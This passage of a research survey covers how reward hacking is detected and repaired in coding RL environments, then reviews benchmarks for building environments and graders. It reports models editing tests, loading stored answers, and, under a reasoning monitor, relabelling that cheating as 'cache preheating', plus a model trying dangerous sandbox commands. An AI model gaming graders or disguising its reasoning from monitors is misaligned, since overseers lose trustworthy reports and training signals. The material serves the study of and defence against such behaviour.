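A detector examines each passing rollout for signs of cheating, such as edits to the tests or a result that changes in a clean sandbox. It ignores the model's written reasoning, so the model has no reason to hide its intentions there. The suspicious rollout keeps its reward. Meanwhile, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, proposes a repair that must pass three checks:

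1. The instruction and the existing tests stay intact.
2. The exploit fails.
3. The reference solution and earlier honest solutions pass.

These checks also protect against false alarms. If the detector flags a correct solution, the repair would have to reject that solution while still accepting the reference solution, which does the same thing. The detector raised 448 false alarms in two runs, and the checks rejected every resulting repair. In the version with copying, the system also applies successful repairs to similar repositories.

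The table shows the share of training rollouts that cheated, and the share of 120 new tasks that the trained model really solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Method | Cheating in training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| No reward for flagged rollouts | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Flagged rollouts left out of the update (masking) | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair before training | 37.2% | 20.8% |
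| Repair before training, copied to similar repositories | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repair during training, copied to similar repositories | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Repair during training cut cheating from 36.9% to 0.06%, but penalties and masking nearly eliminated it too. The methods differ in how they affect honest work. The penalty hit more than ten times as many correct solutions as real exploits, often because the correct ones exceeded a time limit in the clean sandbox. Masking left 18.2% of the groups with no differences in reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

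The effect of the other penalties depended heavily on the detector. When a monitor read the model's reasoning and penalized signs of cheating, cheating rose to 39.6%. The model had learned to call loading stored test answers "cache preheating". A monitor that saw only the code, without comments, almost stopped the cheating, and the model solved 39.2% of the new tasks.

The evidence on timing is weaker. Models solved 56 of the 120 tasks with repair during training and 50 with the best version of repair before training. The error ranges overlap widely, and Lu and colleagues appear to have trained only one model per method, so the difference could partly be luck. In another run, repairs took effect 50 steps late, and the score fell to 39.2%, even though cheating stayed below 0.4%.

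The comparison also used a weak form of advance repair. It fixed only what the untrained model could already exploit, which was just nine repositories before copying. Zeng and colleagues instead use a dedicated attacker that reads the grader. Copying helps more here than it might elsewhere, because 32 repositories share each type of weakness. The model was also small and edited code in a single turn, while an agent would run a long sequence of commands.

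A separate experiment by Lu and colleagues supports continuing repairs. It used 32 tasks with secure sandboxes but only two or three tests each. One task asks for a mathematical function of a number, and its examples use 3 and 7, which both give 1. The model learned to return 1 for every number of the form 2^k − 1, which is wrong for 15. The system looks for such faults by generating new inputs and checking whether passing solutions disagree on them. It then adds tests for the inputs where they disagree, which lowered cheating from 22.3% to 2.1%.

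Xiaomi combines the two approaches, attacking its environments before training and auditing rollouts while the model trains. It gives confirmed hacks zero reward and uses them to find further weaknesses in the environments.

However, the ability to repair graders during training does not justify starting with bad ones. Lu and colleagues also tried beginning repairs after a model had already learned to cheat. Cheating on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the model still cheated in 85.7% of its attempts at new tasks with unrepaired weaknesses.

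## Which parts of this work do software-engineering and machine-learning research benchmarks test?

A model's score on a coding benchmark mostly measures how well it works in an environment someone else built. Six software-engineering and machine-learning research benchmarks show how much of the work of building an environment such scores cover.

### The six benchmarks

Each SWE-bench Verified task gives the agent a real bug report and the repository as it was before the fix, in a container with the project's dependencies already installed. The agent has to write a patch, which hidden tests grade as pass or fail. SWE-Bench Pro works the same way but involves larger changes, and its instructions also list requirements and the names of new functions that the tests call.

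Terminal-Bench gives an agent an instruction and a command line in a running container. A script then checks the final state of the machine, for instance whether a server responds or a file has the right contents.

OpenAI's MLE-bench consists of old competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. For each one, the agent receives a description, training data, and test inputs without the answers. It trains a model and submits predictions. The score is the share of competitions in which its predictions would have won a medal against the original entrants.

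RE-Bench comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Each problem in the benchmark has a working but poor starting solution and a scoring program. In one, the agent has to speed up a program for graphics processors. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and a score of 1 means the agent matched an expert's reference solution. METR designed the problems so that most experts can make progress in eight hours, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

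PaperBench, also from OpenAI, requires the agent to replicate a machine-learning paper without its authors' code. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications, and writes a repository with a script that reruns the experiments. The grader runs this script on a fresh machine, and a language model then compares the code and results with a rubric. The papers' rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total.

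| Benchmark | Tasks | Time limit | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Depends on who runs it | Saturated, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 92%; OpenAI no longer recommends it |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 public tasks, 642 after repair | Depends on who runs it | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the original; Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired version |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Different for each task | 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88% for Claude Mythos |
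| MLE-bench | 75 | 24 hours | 16.9% at launch in 2024 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Probably too short for the best models |
| PaperBench | 20 | 12 hours in the first experiments | 21.0% at launch in April 2025 |

The Terminal-Bench scores come from *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, and newer models have appeared since. The launch results for MLE-bench and PaperBench don't describe current models. For RE-Bench, the best clue to current performance is METR's estimate of how long a task leading models can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a figure of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, twice the length of an RE-Bench problem.

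### What the agent gets and what the builder makes

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists four parts that its builders make from a pull request: the repository at the commit before the change, an instruction, a sandbox in which the tests run, and a verifier. An agent that attempts a SWE-bench task does nearly the reverse of this work. It receives the first three parts and has to write a patch, which the builder already has from the pull request. The verifier then checks the agent's patch.

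Research benchmarks usually have the same division. *RLE-Bench* (2026), a set of 51 robot-learning tasks, defines a task as

τ = (I, E_dev, B, A, E_eval, M)

Six components exist before the agent starts: the instruction (I), the environment in which the agent works (E_dev), its budget of time and computing (B), the required form of the program it must submit (A), a separate environment for evaluation (E_eval), and the verifier (M). *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is built from five published papers. It keeps their data, evaluation programs and baseline methods, and removes only the new method each paper proposed. The agent has to find a method that beats the baselines, but never has to decide how to measure success.

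Cheng and colleagues also observe that most work on agents treats the environment as an input. But the pattern has exceptions. In the table, "ready-made" means the benchmark includes the finished part, "similar" means the agent does related work, and "direct" means the agent must produce the part itself.

| Part | SWE-bench Verified and Pro | Terminal-Bench | MLE-bench and RE-Bench | PaperBench |
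|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Ready-made | Ready-made; similar in tasks about servers and virtual machines | Ready-made | Similar: the code must run on a fresh machine |
| Dependencies | Ready-made | Direct in some tasks | Mostly ready-made | Direct |
| Task instances | Ready-made | Ready-made | Ready-made | Ready-made |
| Grader | Ready-made; similar when agents write their own tests | Ready-made | Ready-made; similar in MLE-bench, where agents need a way to estimate their score | Ready-made |
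| Trial runs | Similar: agents test their own patch | Similar | Similar: agents compare experiments | Similar: agents rerun experiments |
| Repair of exploits | Absent | Similar in a few security tasks | Absent | Absent |

**Sandbox and dependencies.** Several tasks in Terminal-Bench would be familiar to someone who builds environments. In one, the agent builds a decades-old version of the graphics program POV-Ray from source. In another, it makes a Python package with compiled parts work with a newer version of NumPy; version conflicts like this often break old repositories. In a third, it sets up a web server that publishes whatever a user pushes to a Git repository.

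In tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, the agent only adds something to a machine that already runs. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes 700 training tasks in this style, all of which start in a working container that the builder has to supply. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, uses the Harbor format for such tasks, so the builder writes the Dockerfile, the instruction and the tests.

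PaperBench comes closer to the builder's job because the agent's script must work on a machine the agent has never used. Some of the papers the agent must replicate are about reinforcement learning, so it may also have to install simulators, although it usually doesn't have to write its own.

*When AI builds itself* mentions a benchmark for reproducing published results on which success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. The figures fit CORE-Bench, which provides a paper's code and, at its hardest level, requires the agent to install the dependencies and find the right commands. They can't refer to PaperBench, which appeared only in 2025. If the benchmark is CORE-Bench, models have already mastered one direct test of installing dependencies. The dedicated set-up benchmarks, such as the one by Cheng and colleagues, test this skill across more programming languages.

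None of the six benchmarks tests whether an agent can confine another agent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes training a model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks in containers without network access. The model still tried dangerous commands. The guide recommends a filter to keep it from damaging the sandbox or sabotaging the tests, but SWE-bench does not require the agent being tested to write one.

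**Task instances.** All six benchmarks provide the instruction, so they test whether the agent can understand one but not whether it can write one. The agent's job in SWE-Bench Pro is even further from the builder's, because somebody has already compared the instruction with the tests and listed the requirements and function names.

Agents on these benchmarks do some work related to building a grader. A good agent on SWE-bench writes a test that reproduces the bug before trying to fix it. In MLE-bench, the answers are hidden, so the agent usually sets aside part of the training data to estimate how well its model will do. If that sample differs from the hidden test data, the agent may choose the wrong model. This tests measurement, but the agent only has to measure its own work, whereas a builder's grader has to handle solutions the builder never thought of.

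*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can act as the grader by judging whether a rollout succeeded. It contains 155 tasks and 516 labelled rollouts from web search, data systems and graphical applications. Judges that could inspect the environment did better than judges that only read the record of the rollout, though they still made many mistakes. The benchmark does not test whether a model can write the standard for success, which a builder also has to do.

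Every competent agent runs its own code before submitting it, much as a builder does trial runs with the reference solution. But the *K2-Horizon* team also has a solver attempt each accepted task, and a judge then decides whether the task is worth training on. None of the six benchmarks involves estimating how often another model will succeed.

**Repair of exploits.** Terminal-Bench has one task in which the agent writes a filter that removes scripts from web pages without damaging harmless content, and another in which it must get past such a filter. These tasks involve the builder's problem of blocking attacks while letting honest work through, but the attacks the filter must block are fixed in advance. Elsewhere, exploits appear only as something an agent might use to inflate its own score.

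### Benchmarks of building a whole environment

No published benchmark seems to score agents on building a complete training environment, with a sandbox, tasks and a grader. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It asked agents to write a lightweight substitute for a resource-intensive benchmark.

The agent receives the scores of seven models on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1, and records of their rollouts. It has 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a program that grades the answers. During that time, it can test its tasks on the seven models and revise both the tasks and the grader. Afterwards, Zhu and colleagues collect fresh answers from these models and three others that the agent couldn't query, and compare how the models rank on the new and old benchmarks.

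The main measure is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order. Guessing would give the right order for about half of the pairs.

| Agent that built the benchmark | Terminal-Bench, all pairs | Terminal-Bench, pairs with a new model | SWE-bench Verified, all pairs | SWE-bench Verified, pairs with a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 68.2% |
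| GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 41.7% | 61.9% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9% | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.4% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 31.8% |

The best result, 68.9%, is 31 of 45 pairs. A random ranking of ten models would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the best of five random rankings would do so about a third of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the generated benchmarks are far from reliable substitutes. The sample is too small to show much about which agent is better.

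The agents failed in ways that are familiar from grader design. For its SWE-bench substitute, GLM-5.2 built a grader that combined test results, judgements of correctness and checks of the answer's structure, and tried different weights until the grader ordered 75% of the visible pairs correctly. Its final submission ordered only 55% of those pairs correctly on fresh answers, probably because the agent had fitted the grader to the answers it had collected. In six of the ten generated benchmarks, the differences between models were also less than half their original size. On the one that GPT-5.4 wrote for Terminal-Bench, the spread of scores was 6% of the original.

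EvalBuilder leaves out much of the builder's job. Its tasks are prompts that a model answers directly, so nobody has to build a container or preserve its dependencies. It also gives the agent the seven known scores as a target. A benchmark can rank models well without being useful for training. A task that each model solves either always or never may still separate strong models from weak ones, but it would produce no learning in GRPO. The agents tested were a generation or more behind the best models of late 2026.

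Many teams have language models write whole environments, but mostly to produce training material rather than to compare the models that write them. *TRACE* (2026) prompts a model with a description of a skill that another model lacks and examples of the failure. The model must then write an environment with functions that reset the state, describe it, list the allowed actions and carry them out. The environment must also calculate rewards suitable for GRPO.

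The criteria for success vary. *AutoEnv* (2025) generated environments from 100 themes, 75 entirely by language model and 25 with human review, and counted an environment as a success if it passed the system's own validation stages. *CodeMidas* (2026) has an agent create feature-removal tasks, then filters them using rollouts. *AutoGym* (2026) judges generated environments partly by whether they cover a wide range of difficulty and separate strong models from weak ones, a standard close to EvalBuilder's.

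Two other projects measure whether a model learns anything useful from the environments, which is what a builder ultimately cares about. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four recipes for generating terminal environments. Each recipe runs until it has produced 100 environments that pass verification, which took 194 to 210 attempts and 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens. The team then trains a model on each set and tests it on Terminal-Bench. This design could become a benchmark of builders if the recipe stayed the same and the model that writes the environments varied.

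*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) starts by solving a mathematical model of a decision problem. A language model then turns the problem into a story with tools an agent can use, while the solved model supplies the rules and the score. The pipeline made 3,300 environments for a few cents each. Training on three families of problems raised a model's average score from 0.204 to 0.815 on a test of five families, and scores also rose on outside benchmarks such as travel planning. A fairly small language model could do the writing because the right answer had already been computed.

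*Agent^2 RL-Bench* tests the next stage of the work, in which agents receive a workspace with a grading service and have to train a model in it. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, one agent raised the trained model's score from 5.97 to 93.28. On DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, the gain was 2.75 points, which is within noise. None of the benchmark's six tasks requires the agent to build the environment or grader that it uses for training.

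Laboratories may test environment building in private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions internal suites that Anthropic uses to evaluate AI research, but they are not public. Anthropic has published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), but that figure doesn't show how much of the environment building Claude does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined Anthropic from the inside, but it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

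### What changes when the agent becomes the builder

An agent working on a benchmark task can be wrong about whether it has finished, but an independent grader will check. The builder of an environment has no such grader, and running the reference solution shows little about how the environment would grade the thousands of other programs an agent might submit. The builder has to invent some of those programs and can't know whether they include the important ones.

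Time also affects the two jobs differently. The tests in SWE-bench don't change, so a correct patch stays correct. A grader that resists every attack today may fail next month because the model in training has improved, or simply because it has made more attempts. Suppose 1,000 tasks share a grader with a weakness that a model stumbles on once in 100,000 rollouts. In one run of a 500-task benchmark, there is a 0.5% chance that anyone will notice it. A laboratory that trains on the 1,000 tasks in groups of 64, in five separate runs, makes 320,000 rollouts. The chance that the exploit turns up is then

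1 − (1 − 0.00001)^320,000 ≈ 0.96

If a rollout that uses the exploit is the only one in its group of 64 to earn a reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +7.9. Later rollouts are then more likely to use the exploit, so the rate rises above one in 100,000.

Benchmarks also typically have only a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one, as *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out. Suppose an agent gets each of the six parts of a task right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. All six parts would be right in only 0.95^6 = 73.5% of tasks, so a collection of 10,000 would contain about 2,650 faulty ones, even though 95% would look close to perfect as a benchmark score.

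Building tasks in large numbers also has an advantage, because the builder can discard some of them. If automatic checks catch 90% of the faulty tasks and reject no good ones, about 7,615 tasks remain and only 3.5% of them are faulty. An agent taking a benchmark can't discard tasks, because it scores zero on each one it gives up on. The builder therefore needs reliable checks more than a high success rate, which is what benchmarks mostly measure.

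Finally, the value of an environment depends on what a model learns from it. A task can have a clear instruction and a perfect grader and still teach the model nothing new. The only conclusive test is to train on the tasks, which takes far more computation than running a test suite and gives noisier results. Training may also fail to reveal serious faults. Rajan cites an experiment on short Python problems in which training with leaky tests changed the score on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points, so that result alone would have given a builder no reason to repair the tests.

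### Do coding scores predict skill at building environments?

One view is that building environments is ordinary software engineering, so models that do well on coding benchmarks should also do well at building environments. All six parts consist largely of code. Programmers routinely work with containers, installation scripts and test suites, and a program can check much of the result by running the reference solution. Barber and Denain write that building the environment itself mostly takes engineering skill.

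In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) used coding agents to translate slow reinforcement learning environments, some of them large games, into much faster programming languages and frameworks. Each translation cost less than $10 and kept the environment's behaviour the same. The speedup is valuable because such simulations can take up 50% to 90% of training time. However, the agents could test each new environment against the old one, which showed exactly what it should do in every situation, and most builders lack such a complete reference.

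A commenter on a blog post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went further than this view and thought it plausible that AI systems will build many of their own training environments and improve as a result. The commenter asked how anyone could be confident that this was many years away, and gave the example of writing most of the infrastructure that lets a model play Pokémon. The example suits this side of the argument because the game already exists and has a clear measure of progress.

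Zhu and colleagues also lend some support. They conclude from the top results of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 that skill at constructing benchmarks is closely related to skill at coding and research. Their own table makes this doubtful, because GPT-5.4 ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly for Terminal-Bench, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second on one benchmark and last on the other. If coding skill largely determined the results, the agents' ranking should have been more consistent between the two benchmarks.

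On the opposing view, the hard part is deciding what to ask for and imagining how someone might get around it. Barber and Denain call building environments an engineering job, but they say that creating good tasks takes something different. One of their interviewees thought that the best people for it are probably those "who create benchmarks that actually get used". Another said that protecting a grader against reward hacking takes many rounds of revision. Foody, of Mercor, goes further and claims that a model can't reliably write the criteria for its own mistakes.

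Coding benchmarks also don't test whether a model can turn a vague aim into a well-specified task, which anyone building an environment has to do. A fair benchmark needs a clear instruction and a definite way to score the answer, so a model can reach 99% without having to write either. Some evidence from inside the laboratories has the same limit. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier.

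Experiments on graders support this second view, but less strongly than they seem to. Most of the repair tests in Rajan's audit failed on the reference solution, partly because Claude Sonnet 4, the 2025 model that wrote them, made coding errors that a better programmer would make less often. The hardening loop of Zeng and colleagues worked even though the model doing the repairs was weaker than the attacker, so a good procedure may replace some of the judgement that is essential according to the second view.

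The two views differ most over tasks that have no reference to test against. When the builder has a reference, such as a merged pull request, an older version of the environment or a solved equation, they can turn most questions of judgement into checks that a program can run, so coding skill should carry over well. There is no such reference for a useful budget report, or for a customer who wants a model to write code that is pleasant to maintain. The available experiments mostly cover tasks that have a reference, because those are the easiest to study.

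Even if coding skill does carry over, today's scores are a poor measure of it. The leading models now score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified, the repaired SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which leaves little difference between them to base a prediction on. Two models that score 92% and 94% could still differ greatly in how well they write a grader.
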